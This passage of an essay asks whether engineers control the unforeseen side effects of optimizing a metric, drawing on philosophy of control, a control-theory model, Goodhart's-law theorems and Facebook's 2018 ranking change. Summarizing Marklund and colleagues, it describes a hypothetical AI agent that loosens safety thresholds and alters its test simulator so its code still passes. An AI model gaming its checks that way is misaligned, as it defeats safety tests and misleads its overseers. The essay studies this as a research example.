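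Neither stage requires the engineer to know about the insults. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition on responsibility, following Aristotle's distinction between acting in ignorance and acting under compulsion, and their theory is mainly about freedom from compulsion. They can therefore say coherently that the engineer controls the insults without being responsible for them. But this also makes their notion of control weak. Fred passes both stages too, because he would have typed other digits if he had had a reason to, and the reactor would then have exploded. Since Fred counts as having control over saving the reactor, the test does not rule out pure luck, and the separate knowledge condition must rule it out instead.

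Even setting knowledge aside, the account may attribute control too readily. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control* that, in the account's later form, an action is under guidance control if it comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is "moderately" responsive to reasons. The agent must be able to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones, and to act on at least one of them. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would not meet this standard if he could see that $5 million was too much to pay but not that $6 million was.

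Todd and Tognazzini then describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see that yours is too. He appears to pass the test, since he recognizes plenty of reasons and can act on them. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony fails the test because his pattern of recognition makes no sense. But then he would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognize as a reason not to slap her.

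Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The first is to claim that anyone who can recognize some reasons can recognize them all, which is hard to believe. The second is to claim only that anyone who can recognize one reason of a certain type, such as pain, can recognize every reason of that type. But Tony might be unable to recognize any reasons of one type, and his only reasons to hold back might be of that type. The third is to require that the agent can recognize the reason that actually exists.

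The engineer differs from Tony, who knows that the slap will hurt but can't see why that counts against it. She would see that the insults count against the new weight if she knew about them. Whether she meets the added requirement depends on what we take her mechanism to be. If the mechanism is her ordinary judgment, she meets the requirement, because she would take the insults into account if someone mentioned them. If it is the company's routine of launching whatever raises the comment count, she fails, because that routine leaves no room for considering the insults. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no explicit criterion for telling one kind of mechanism from another, so their theory doesn't settle her case.

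### Awareness

Neil Levy and George Sher disagree about whether a person can control what she does not notice. Sher's 2006 article "Out of Control" describes people whom we ordinarily blame for failing to notice things. Alessandra's children distract her, and she forgets that she has left her dog in a hot car. Julian, a ferry pilot, lets his mind wander and runs the ferry onto the rocks. Ryland is so self-absorbed that she tells a story without noticing that it hurts some of her listeners.

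Sher wanted to keep the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, so he looked for a sense in which these people were in control. He argued that a person includes her unconscious beliefs, desires and attitudes as well as her conscious thoughts. If the unconscious ones explain why she failed to see that she was acting wrongly, then on his view she controlled what she did. Ryland's self-absorption explains why she failed to see that her remark was hurtful, so by this account she controlled it.

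In *Restoring Control*, Levy (2007) replies that Sher has explained why Ryland lacked control rather than shown that she had it. Levy holds that "we do not exercise control over anything of which we are unaware." He allows that unconscious representations might guide behaviour, but he finds it mysterious how the *absence* of a representation could. He thinks Sher has abandoned control for a different theory, on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their true selves.

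Levy's own position excuses many people. He imagines Eileen and Eleanor, who both campaign against racism and both have a slight unconscious preference for white faces. They have learned to override it, but doing so takes attention. On one occasion Eileen is tired or distracted through no fault of her own, and she acts on the preference. Levy concludes that she is not to blame, because she differs from Eleanor only in having had bad luck. He does accept that people have indirect control over what they do without thinking if it results from habits they consciously trained or from other earlier choices.

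For Levy, the engineer has no direct control over the insults. Under Sher's condition, whether she controls them depends on why she doesn't know about them. If she never asked because she cares only about the comment count, her attitudes explain her ignorance, and she controls the insults. If nobody could have detected the change, her attitudes don't explain her ignorance, and she doesn't control them. Two engineers with the same software, information and power to change the weight could therefore have different amounts of control because one of them cared less. This is a strange result, since that looks more like a difference in blame than in control.

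A patient known as D.F., who had great difficulty recognizing shapes, may be a counterexample to Levy's principle. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, describe a 1991 experiment in which researchers asked her to post a card through a slot. D.F. sometimes mistook a horizontal object for a vertical one, but she began to turn the card the right way while she was still raising her hand. Something she could not report seems to have guided her movement. Carter and Shepherd leave the case open because philosophers disagree about what D.F. was aware of. Even if she had control without awareness, her case differs from the engineer's, because information about the slot was reaching her hand, while no information about the insults reaches the engineer in any form.

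### Whether control requires knowledge

Beddor and Pavese go further than Levy and define control in terms of knowledge. They hold that a person is in control of doing something if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. They borrow Gilbert Ryle's contrast between a clown who tumbles on purpose and a clumsy person who trips. Both may know that they are tumbling, but only the clown knows it by exercising a skill. The theory also explains why Fred was not in control, since he neither knew the code nor knew that he was typing it.

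A natural alternative is that people are in control if they can adjust what they are doing to keep it on course, as the drone's pilot can. Beddor and Pavese reply that a person can do this only if she successfully monitors what she is doing, which probably just means knowing what she is doing. They argue that even a justified true belief is not enough. For example, Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer. It is a papier-mâché statue, but the arrow passes through it and hits a real deer behind it. Artemis believed with good reason that she was shooting a deer, and she was, but her success was an accident. If Beddor and Pavese are right, feedback matters because it gives people knowledge.

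The engineer does not know that she is raising insults, so on this theory she does not control them. She may not even control the comments. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, describes Susie, who can reliably irritate Ben by smoking. Susie thinks the smell annoys him, but it is actually the noise she makes. Pavese says that Susie does not irritate him intentionally, because her success is too much of a coincidence. The engineer may likewise believe that the new weight encourages friendly discussion, when it actually produces comments by starting quarrels. But she has a better claim to control than Susie, because she checks the result and would withdraw the change if it failed.

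Someone who can't check the results has less control. Pavese discusses a case from Adam Carter and Jesús Navarro in which Ana and María make grenades for a distant battlefield and discover that they read their instructions differently. Ana's grenades work and María's are duds, but neither finds out, because no news comes back from the front. Carter and Navarro hold that Ana still knows how to make grenades. Pavese argues that if someone forced her to carry on, her success would be too far outside her control to count as intentional. An engineer who could change the weight but never saw the comment count would be in much the same position as Ana.

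Carter and Shepherd think the knowledge theory is circular and too demanding. It is circular, they argue, because exercising know-how involves carrying out an intention in the right way, and the most natural explanation of "the right way" is that the person is in control. To show that it is too demanding, they cite the footballer Megan Rapinoe, who put 48 percent of her shots on target, and the golfer Justin Rose, who holed 43 percent of his putts from 10 to 15 feet. Both were among the best in the world and obviously had considerable control over the ball. But they missed more often than they succeeded, so neither could know that a particular attempt was succeeding.

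Carter and Shepherd also describe a patient whose hand is paralysed and has no feeling. Because of bad information, the patient believes the paralysis will end at noon. By luck it does, and the patient then clenches the hand without looking at it. Carter and Shepherd hold that the patient controls the movement without knowing that it is happening. If they are right, the case also counts against the view that control always needs feedback.

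Defenders of the knowledge theory can weaken its requirement. Beddor and Pavese suggest that a person might only need to know that she is taking some step that could lead to success. Carter and Shepherd reply that this step may be risky too, since a player who relies on a certain spin may get it right only 65 percent of the time. Pavese answers that people can know that success is *sufficiently likely*, where the required likelihood varies with the task. This fits Rapinoe and Rose much better than requiring them to know that they will succeed. In *Easy Practical Knowledge*, Kearl and Carter take a middle position, on which exercising a skill justifies a person's beliefs about what she is doing, though in unfavourable conditions these beliefs may fall short of knowledge.

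The dispute makes little difference to whether the engineer controls the insults. Rapinoe, Rose and the patient with the paralysed hand are all trying to do what they supposedly do without knowledge, so none of these cases shows that people can control something they have never thought about. Even on Shepherd's account, which does not require knowledge, the engineer does not exercise control over the insults.

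### Prediction, feedback and preference

These arguments often conflate three things that a person may have or lack separately: the ability to *predict* an outcome before she acts, *feedback* about it afterwards, and a *preference* about it, so that what she expects or observes gives her a reason to choose one action over another.

Feedback can sometimes replace prediction. A guest who doesn't know which way to turn a shower tap for hot water can turn it a little, feel what happens, and adjust it until the temperature is right. This works because the water responds quickly and a mistake does little harm. If the water took ten minutes to respond, she would probably scald herself or give up. Fred could not have used trial and error, because he had time for only one attempt. When an effect is slow or irreversible, people need to predict it.

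Controlling an outcome also requires a preference about it, which is easier to overlook. The chairman in Knobe's experiment knew that his program would harm the environment, and he could presumably have had the damage measured every week. But he didn't care about the damage, so no forecast or measurement of it would have changed what he did. He could have controlled the harm, but he left it to follow from his pursuit of profit. tsvibt includes this requirement when loosely describing control as what happens when "values or drives are making themselves felt". A thermostat has no values, but its setting serves as the preference.

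Preference, prediction and feedback don't give control without influence. Someone who hates rain, reads an accurate forecast and watches the sky still can't control the weather. The engineer, by contrast, can influence the insults but has none of the other three. A colleague who had seen similar changes elsewhere could give her a prediction, and software that recognized insults could give her feedback. The company could supply a preference by deciding that it wanted fewer insults, but she could do little to achieve that while nobody could predict or count them. A daily count wouldn't help either if nobody cared about the number.

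## Whether controlling a cause means controlling its effects

The engineer who raised the comment weight affects the number of insults, but on most accounts of control that isn't enough for her to control it, because she doesn't know it has changed. According to the transfer premise, whoever controls a cause also controls its effects. If that is true, she controls the number of insults because she controls the ranking that produces them, whether or not she knows about them.

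The premise that controlling a cause means controlling its effects must be true in some cases, because people control nearly everything outside their own bodies by controlling its causes. A driver controls a car's speed with a pedal, and a baker controls how brown the bread gets by setting the oven. But the argument about engineers depends on the premise being true even of effects that nobody expects.

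### Known, unknown and shifting links

Suppose a farmer waters a field by raising a sluice gate. She has learned over many summers that each notch puts about two centimetres of water on the field by evening. If she wants six centimetres, she raises the gate three notches. Her control over the gate gives her control over the water, because she knows how the depth of the water depends on the height of the gate, and that relation stays the same from day to day.

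Some of the water also seeps into a marsh a few miles away, where mosquitoes breed. Nobody has traced the mosquitoes to her gate. Each notch she opens it adds mosquitoes as reliably as it adds water to the field, so the two effects differ mainly in what she knows about them. Yet when she chooses three notches, she isn't choosing a number of mosquitoes, and if the nearby village wanted fewer, she wouldn't know she could help. She already controls the gate, so once somebody explains the connection, she can use it to control the mosquitoes too.

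A causal link can also be well known but too unstable for control of the cause to give control of the effect. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, discusses early steam engines, whose speed depended on both their steam supply and their workload. A worker who held the valve at one setting would control the steam perfectly, but the engine would slow down whenever somebody attached another loom. The Watt governor controls the speed better than a fixed valve because it lets the steam vary. As the engine speeds up, two balls on a spinning spindle swing outward and narrow the throttle, and as it slows down they drop and widen it. Weinberger points out that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand and that the speed still depends slightly on the load, although people usually describe it as constant.

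Whether one variable affects another can depend on the surroundings. For a gas at equilibrium, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature, and Weinberger uses this law to show that which variables affect which depends on the container. Heating a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin in a rigid sealed tank raises its pressure by 10 percent. If the tank has a freely moving piston instead, the volume rises by 10 percent and the pressure stays the same. An experimenter who has been controlling the pressure by heating a tank with a locked piston will therefore lose that control if a colleague releases the piston without telling her, even though she can still control the temperature just as well.

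The engineer is in a worse position than the farmer or the worker. She doesn't know that the weight affects insults, and even if she learned how much it affects them, users and publishers might respond to it differently next year.

The transfer premise is plausible if it is limited to people who know how the effect depends on the cause and can keep up when that dependence changes. But these people would expect the effect, so the limited premise doesn't help an argument about unforeseen side effects. The premise is also true in nearly every case if "control" means only influence. But then the argument shows only that engineers influence the side effect, which its second premise already states. The original argument seems to prove more because it uses "control" in a demanding sense for the metric and a weak sense for the side effect.

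### The off-switch

The strongest defence of the premise is that engineers can switch the system off. Somebody with the authority could quickly restore the old ranking weights, and the extra insults would disappear. The new ranking's effects therefore continue only because the people in charge allow them, and on this view those people control all the effects, including the ones they haven't noticed.

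The switch gives the engineer a power that the feed's readers don't have, but she can only use it to change all the effects together. Restoring the old weights removes the extra insults along with the extra comments and whatever return visits those comments brought. She can't use the switch to get 0.52 comments per user with only 2 percent of them insults. Similarly, a passenger who can pull a train's emergency cord decides whether the train goes on, but she doesn't control its speed or the temperature in the carriage, although both depend on her leaving the cord alone.

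A platform has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and some combination of them may well keep the comments and lose the insults. To find that combination, someone would have to compare settings by how many insults each produces, and the company doesn't count insults.

The company can use the switch at any time, but it also needs a reason to, and it has none if nobody counts the insults. Once somebody reports the harm, leaving the switch alone becomes a decision to keep the bundle, as when Facebook refused a fix for its 2018 ranking. Such a decision shows control over whether the bundle continues, but not necessarily over how large each effect in it will be.

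A further difficulty is that stopping a cause may not stop its effects. For example, blowing out a match does not put out a forest fire it has started. Whether an effect fades after its cause is gone depends on what else sustains it, which is easiest to see in a small mathematical model.

### A metric that stands still while its side effect grows

Let x1 be the target metric, measured from its old level, so that 0 stands for the old number of comments and 1 for the number the company wants. Let x2 be a side effect, such as the amount of provocative writing by publishers, also measured from its old level. A prime marks a rate of change per month:

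- x1′ = u
- x2′ = a·x2 + b·x1

The engineer chooses u, so she can move the metric as she likes. The number b measures how strongly the metric affects the side effect, and a describes how the side effect changes when nothing acts on it. If a is negative, provocative writing declines without encouragement, perhaps because readers tire of it. If a is positive, existing provocative writing leads to more of it, perhaps because publishers copy one another.

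Suppose that the engineer quickly raises the metric to 1 and holds it there, that b is 0.02 per month, and that the side effect starts at 0. After t months it has reached

x2 = (b/a)·(e^(a·t) − 1).

With a = −0.1, the side effect levels off at 0.2, where its natural decline balances the metric's push of 0.02 a month. If a is 0.1 instead, the side effect never levels off.

| Months | x2 if a = −0.1 | x2 if a = 0.1 | x2 if a = 0.1 and the metric returns to 0 after month 12 |
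|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

The metric stays at 1 throughout in both middle columns, so someone who watched only the metric couldn't tell the two cases apart. In one, the side effect has almost stopped growing, while in the other it grows fifteenfold between the end of the first year and the end of the third.

The last column shows the result of using the off-switch after a year. The metric no longer adds to the provocative writing, but by then publishers are copying one another, so it keeps growing, from 0.46 to 5.1. This is still less than if nothing had been done. If a were −0.1, the side effect would instead halve about every seven months after the switch was used.

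Control engineers describe what the table shows in terms of a system's *zero dynamics*. *Multi-Observer Output Feedback Stabilization of a Class of Uncertain Nonminimum-Phase Systems* (Santos, Queiroz and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into a measured output and an unmeasured internal part. The zero dynamics are what the internal part does while the output stays at zero. In the engineer's model, they are x2′ = a·x2. Holding the metric at 1 instead of 0 adds a constant b to the equation, but the sign of a still determines whether the side effect settles down or grows without bound. Engineers call a system *minimum phase* if its zero dynamics die out, and *nonminimum phase* if they don't.

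Reversing a truck with a trailer is an example of unstable zero dynamics. If the driver keeps the truck on a straight line, any slight angle between truck and trailer grows until the trailer jackknifes. The truck's path can be flawless until then. To prevent the jackknife, she has to watch the trailer and steer the truck off the straight line for a while.

### What the engineer could do and what she can see

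The trailer example suggests that the engineer might also be able to control the side effect by giving up control of the metric. This holds in the model. A system is *controllable* if its levers could take it from any state to any other in a finite time. To test this, we write the direct effect of u as the column (1, 0), since u acts only on the metric. A change in the metric then pushes the side effect at the rate b, which gives the column (0, b). As long as b isn't zero, neither column is a multiple of the other, so the matrix they form has rank 2, the same as the number of variables, and the system is controllable.

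So the engineer can control the side effect. Suppose that a = 0.1 and that the side effect is 0.46 after 12 months. She could cut the metric almost at once to −5, a drop below its old level five times as large as her original increase. Comments would suffer badly, but the side effect would shrink to zero in a little over six months, and she could then bring the metric back to 0.

However, she would have to know how large the side effect was. If she waited until month 24, when it has reached 2.0, the same cut would only slow its growth. If she made the cut when there was no side effect to remove, she would lose the comments for nothing and push publishers below their old level of provocation, which in the model would then keep falling.

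She can't tell from the metric which of these situations she is in. A system is *observable* if you can work out every variable from a record of the measured output and the levers. The metric reflects x1 but not x2, so it gives the row (1, 0). Its rate of change depends only on u, so the next row is (0, 0). Together these rows have rank 1, and observability requires rank 2. Two platforms could have identical records of comments and adjustments while provocative writing stood at 0 on one and 7.1 on the other, and no analysis of those records could distinguish them.

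This would change if the side effect affected the metric. Santos and colleagues designed a controller for nonminimum-phase systems that uses only the measured output. In their simulation, the output and the hidden variable both start at 3, and the controller brings both to zero. It estimates the hidden variable from that variable's effect on the output, and it temporarily lets the output leave its target to push the hidden variable back, much as the driver does with the truck. In the engineer's model, x2 has no effect on x1 because it doesn't appear in the equation for x1.

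Suppose instead that provocative writing gradually drove commenters away. The engineer would have to make larger and larger adjustments to hold the metric at 1. The metric would stay flat, but someone who knew the equations could calculate the side effect from the size of those adjustments. A company might therefore learn something about hidden damage from how hard its staff have to work to keep a metric steady.

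A cleverer rule for setting u would not remove the problem. Berger (2019), in *Tracking with prescribed performance for linear non-minimum phase systems*, gives a two-variable system that is controllable but stays nonminimum phase under every rule that sets u in proportion to the two variables. The zero dynamics describe how the system behaves while its output is held still, and no rule for holding it still can change them. Berger instead steers towards a new output built from the hidden part of the system, which requires knowing something about the equations and measuring additional variables. The equivalent step for a platform would be to replace or supplement its target metric, and it could not do that well without measuring something it had previously ignored.

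### A second lever

Instead of giving up the metric, the engineer could look for another way to act on the side effect. Suppose she can lower the ranking of provocative posts, and call the strength of this measure v:

x2′ = a·x2 + b·x1 + v

With the metric at 1, she sets v = −k·x2 − b. The −b term cancels the metric's influence on the side effect, and the −k·x2 term counteracts the side effect in proportion to its size. This leaves x2′ = (a − k)·x2, so the side effect decays toward zero if k is greater than a. With a = 0.1 and k = 0.3, a side effect of 0.46 falls to about 0.04 in a year while the metric stays at 1.

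In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen reached a related conclusion about economic policy. According to Tinbergen's rule, a government that wants to reach several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. A central bank whose only instrument is its interest rate can target inflation, but must then accept whatever exchange rate results.

With u alone, the engineer is in the bank's position. If she holds the metric at 1, the side effect can stay constant only at −b/a. When a is 0.1, that value is −0.2, and any departure from it grows. The system is still controllable, but this means only that she can bring both variables to chosen values at some moment, not that she can keep them there. A company that wants lasting growth in comments and a lasting limit on provocation needs to keep them there.

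Having enough instruments doesn't guarantee success. Berger studies systems with as many inputs as outputs, and the unstable ones still require extra measurements. The engineer's rule for v likewise contains x2, so she can't apply it without measuring provocative writing. A poor measurement may not be enough. If her measure picks up only a quarter of the side effect, the effective value of k drops from 0.3 to 0.075, which is less than a, and the side effect keeps growing.

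She can do without measurement if the side effect starts at exactly 0 and she knows b exactly, because she can then set v = −b from the beginning. But suppose she estimates b at 0.019 when it is really 0.02. If a = 0.1, the uncancelled 0.001 produces a side effect of 0.36 after three years and 4.0 after five. If a = −0.1, the same error never produces a side effect larger than 0.01. A decent prediction may therefore be enough to control an effect that dies down by itself, but when an effect feeds on itself, even a small prediction error eventually produces a large side effect, and only measurement can correct it.

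The model leaves out a lot. The values of a and b here are invented, and nobody has estimated them from these equations for a real platform. Exponential growth can't continue for long, because publishers and reading time are limited. A real engineer can't raise comments at will, and demoting provocative posts would lose her some comments, so her two levers would interfere with each other. Most importantly, a and b stay constant in the model, whereas the steam engine and the gas show how easily such links can shift. The model does show that someone can fully control a metric without having any idea what its side effect is doing, but we need evidence to determine whether a particular side effect fades or feeds on itself.

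### What happens to the things a metric omits

In the two-variable model, the side effect grows even though nobody is still pushing the metric up. Platforms, however, usually keep pushing. Researchers often discuss the results under the name *Goodhart's law*, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

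Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about when this does serious damage. In their model a person gives a robot a *proxy*, meaning a simplified stand-in for everything the person values. A target metric can play that role. They make five assumptions:

- The state of the world consists of a number of attributes, and people always prefer more of each, other things being equal.
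- The attributes compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy increases with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The robot can move the world to any state that the resources allow, and it pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

If the robot eventually settles on a state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy through an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would not yet be at its highest value, so the robot would not have settled.

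The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that none of them can fall below zero and that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and quality and 5 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers optimize the sum of revenue and quality because those two are easier to measure. At first, spare resources let revenue and quality rise to 5 each without reducing diversity or well-being, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. After that, the proxy can still rise, but only by drawing resources away from diversity and well-being. Revenue and quality end at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being end at 0, and the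 total falls to about 14.1.

This first result leaves open how bad the final state is. The main theorem adds a condition, roughly that for any level of value, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. More exactly, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

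In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows that much depends on that proviso. Neth considers a world with only happiness and beauty, where overall value is their sum and neither can fall below zero. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Overall value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each, even though all the beauty is lost. The theorem doesn't rule out this rise, because beauty couldn't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness.

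Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes reasonable ways of measuring value. The condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Yet one can rescale value to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states, and the optimizer will still do the same damage. So the condition fails in some cases where proxies do harm, and holds in some where they do none.

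Omitting a good from the proxy can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, two goods draw equally on a total budget of 5, but one is worth twice as much as the other. A proxy that counts only the more valuable good leads to spending the whole budget on it, which is also what somebody who valued both would do.

For recommenders, the assumption about what the robot can reach is the hardest to accept. An engineer can't set revenue, diversity and well-being separately. She changes weights, and each change affects several of them at once. Within the range her weights can reach, comments and well-being might rise together, and then leaving well-being out of the metric would do little harm. The theorem also describes only where an optimizer ends up after pursuing the proxy as far as possible, not how long the damage takes, and a company may stop long before that point.

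### Results that extend or limit the theorem

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including everything people value in the metric doesn't always solve the problem, because the metric can still give the wrong weight to each thing. In their example, a program runs a restaurant. It has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and it counts more of either as better, but its budget forces it to trade one against the other. If it puts enough weight on meals, it will serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

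Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the states in which nobody can improve one attribute without reducing another, which economists call the Pareto frontier. If people would regard some state on that frontier as terrible, there is a metric that includes every attribute, rises with each of them, and leads an optimizer to that state. The theorem shows only that such a metric exists, and they acknowledge that it gives no probability that a real training process would produce one. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since optimizing such a metric at least leaves no attribute that could be improved without reducing another.

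Trouble can also arise when a company's metric is only a means to its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but then commits the agent to a long period without any. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate state, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying in that state forever.

Other results suggest that mild optimization of an imperfect metric can be safe where extreme optimization is not. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a highly capable agent pursuing an objective that its designer fixed in advance. In one example, an energy company rewards a software agent for reducing power outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them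 and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an objective safe enough for such an agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. An agent that acted at random would do no great harm, because finding the dangerous loopholes takes skill. They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information the designer can convey, optimizing some objective to a limited degree does better than acting without any information. The first theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at least about those outside a known group of similar outcomes. People can often generalize better than that, and Marklund and colleagues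 leave a fuller treatment to later work.

How far one can safely optimize a metric also depends on the kind of error in it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a metric as the sum of the real goal and an error. If both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even when scores are already extremely high. For example, if the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, the goal makes up, on average, about 80 percent of a very high score, even though the correlation between score and goal among those top cases shrinks towards zero.

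Optimizing the score works badly if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from real success. In the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which heavier tails make further optimization first useless and then harmful. For a platform, the error might be comments from quarrels rather than worthwhile discussion. Choosing posts with more comments may still favour good discussions if most quarrels are small, but if a few are gigantic, they will dominate the top of the feed.

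An engineer who knows these results can expect that optimizing an incomplete metric hard enough may damage something it omits. But the theorems don't show what will be damaged on a particular platform or when the damage will start, so they can't provide the knowledge that the transfer premise assumes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask how much an off-switch would help, and they assume one far better than any real switch. At regular intervals, the person sees the entire state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits, and can stop the robot or give it a new proxy. In the worst case even this switch achieves nothing, because between two inspections the robot might destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off at the start, which gains nothing.

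The person can do better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when that helps the proxy and never wastes the resources this frees. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Small changes that raise such a proxy are guaranteed to raise overall value. Once the world has changed enough for other attributes to matter more, the person replaces the proxy and continues. This works only if the robot changes the world little between inspections and the person inspects the omitted attributes as well as the proxy.

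## Facebook's 2018 change of ranking metric

In January 2018, Facebook began to rank its News Feed by a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The result resembled the invented example, in which an engineer raises the number of comments and publishers respond with provocative posts that nobody at the company counts. But Facebook's staff discovered much of what was happening within about a year, and their memos show who knew what, and when.

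The memos became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Wall Street Journal first reported on the metric in Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Many of the documents are notes that employees posted for colleagues to read and dispute. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the company's integrity staff, who work against harmful content, explains why outsiders easily misread them. A memo is good evidence of what its author believed when writing it, but weaker evidence that the author was right or that anyone senior agreed.

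### A metric built in a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all fell during 2017, and the number of original posts kept falling, as it had for years. The company feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that the growing share of video and other professional content was the cause.

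Facebook responded with a points system. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff set the points in little more than a month at the end of 2017. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used the results of experiments, in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. In the final version, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" 5 points, and a "significant" comment 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five or so different words. Staff then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

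Suppose one post gets 100 likes, and another gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments. The first scores 100. The second scores 420, with 20 points from likes, 100 from angry reactions and 300 from comments. Even if every response to the second post came from strangers, it would score 126. A friendly comment and an insult of the same length earned the same points. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, told Metz that the company's research looked quite limited, because the document describing it did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The surveys also found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text earned 30 points.

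MSI was Facebook's target metric. To raise it, the company ranked posts largely by the interactions it predicted they would produce. A company spokeswoman told Metz that this was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said that Facebook had tried the new scale at three strengths on some users before the launch.

### What Facebook expected

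Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. It was meant to increase interaction between people, which he said was better for their well-being than passively watching videos. According to the internal documents, Facebook also had a business reason, which was to stop the decline in comments.

Facebook also foresaw two drawbacks. Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on the site, and Axios reported that Facebook expected publishers' pages to lose reach, video watch time and referral traffic (clicks through to publishers' own websites). In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News and 46 percent at Breitbart, compared with the previous six months. By Duff's test the lost visits were a side effect, because the plan would have worked just as well if readers had gone to the publishers' websites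 directly. That holds even if Facebook intended part of the loss, as one could argue it did, since a feed has limited room and Zuckerberg wanted people to consume less professional content.

The people who approved the change do not seem to have expected publishers and political parties to adopt outrage as a strategy. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but could not understand how the change might backfire because the platform had become too complex.

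Someone at the company had come close to predicting it, however. Facebook had counted a reaction as five likes since 2017, and Nieman Lab (2021) quotes a staff member who asked whether this would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that another staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could inadvertently let in spam, abuse and clickbait, and that a colleague replied that this was possible.

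These employees worried about which posts the software would pick, not about how people would change what they wrote. That change was probably foreseeable in outline. News organizations had recently rebuilt much of their output around video because Facebook told them that video attracted engagement, a "pivot to video" that CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) recalls. A reasonable person who knew this would have expected publishers to adapt again, and could have guessed the direction from the staff member's question. It would have been much harder to predict that some European parties would tell Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

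### The metric works

By August 2018, Facebook's tests showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. People were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. By contrast, a November 2019 research note, which Metz describes, credits MSI with raising likes, comments, revenue, daily users and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds throughout 2018. The two accounts may differ about time spent because time on the platform includes more than the feed.

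The engineers did not fully control even these numbers. In April 2018 they found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September they were combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook. Still, the company exercised control through feedback, since it cared about daily users, counted them, noticed a loss and changed the ranking within about five months.

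The change also had some good effects. According to one memo, posts shared by people's close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than material from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

### How the side effects came to light

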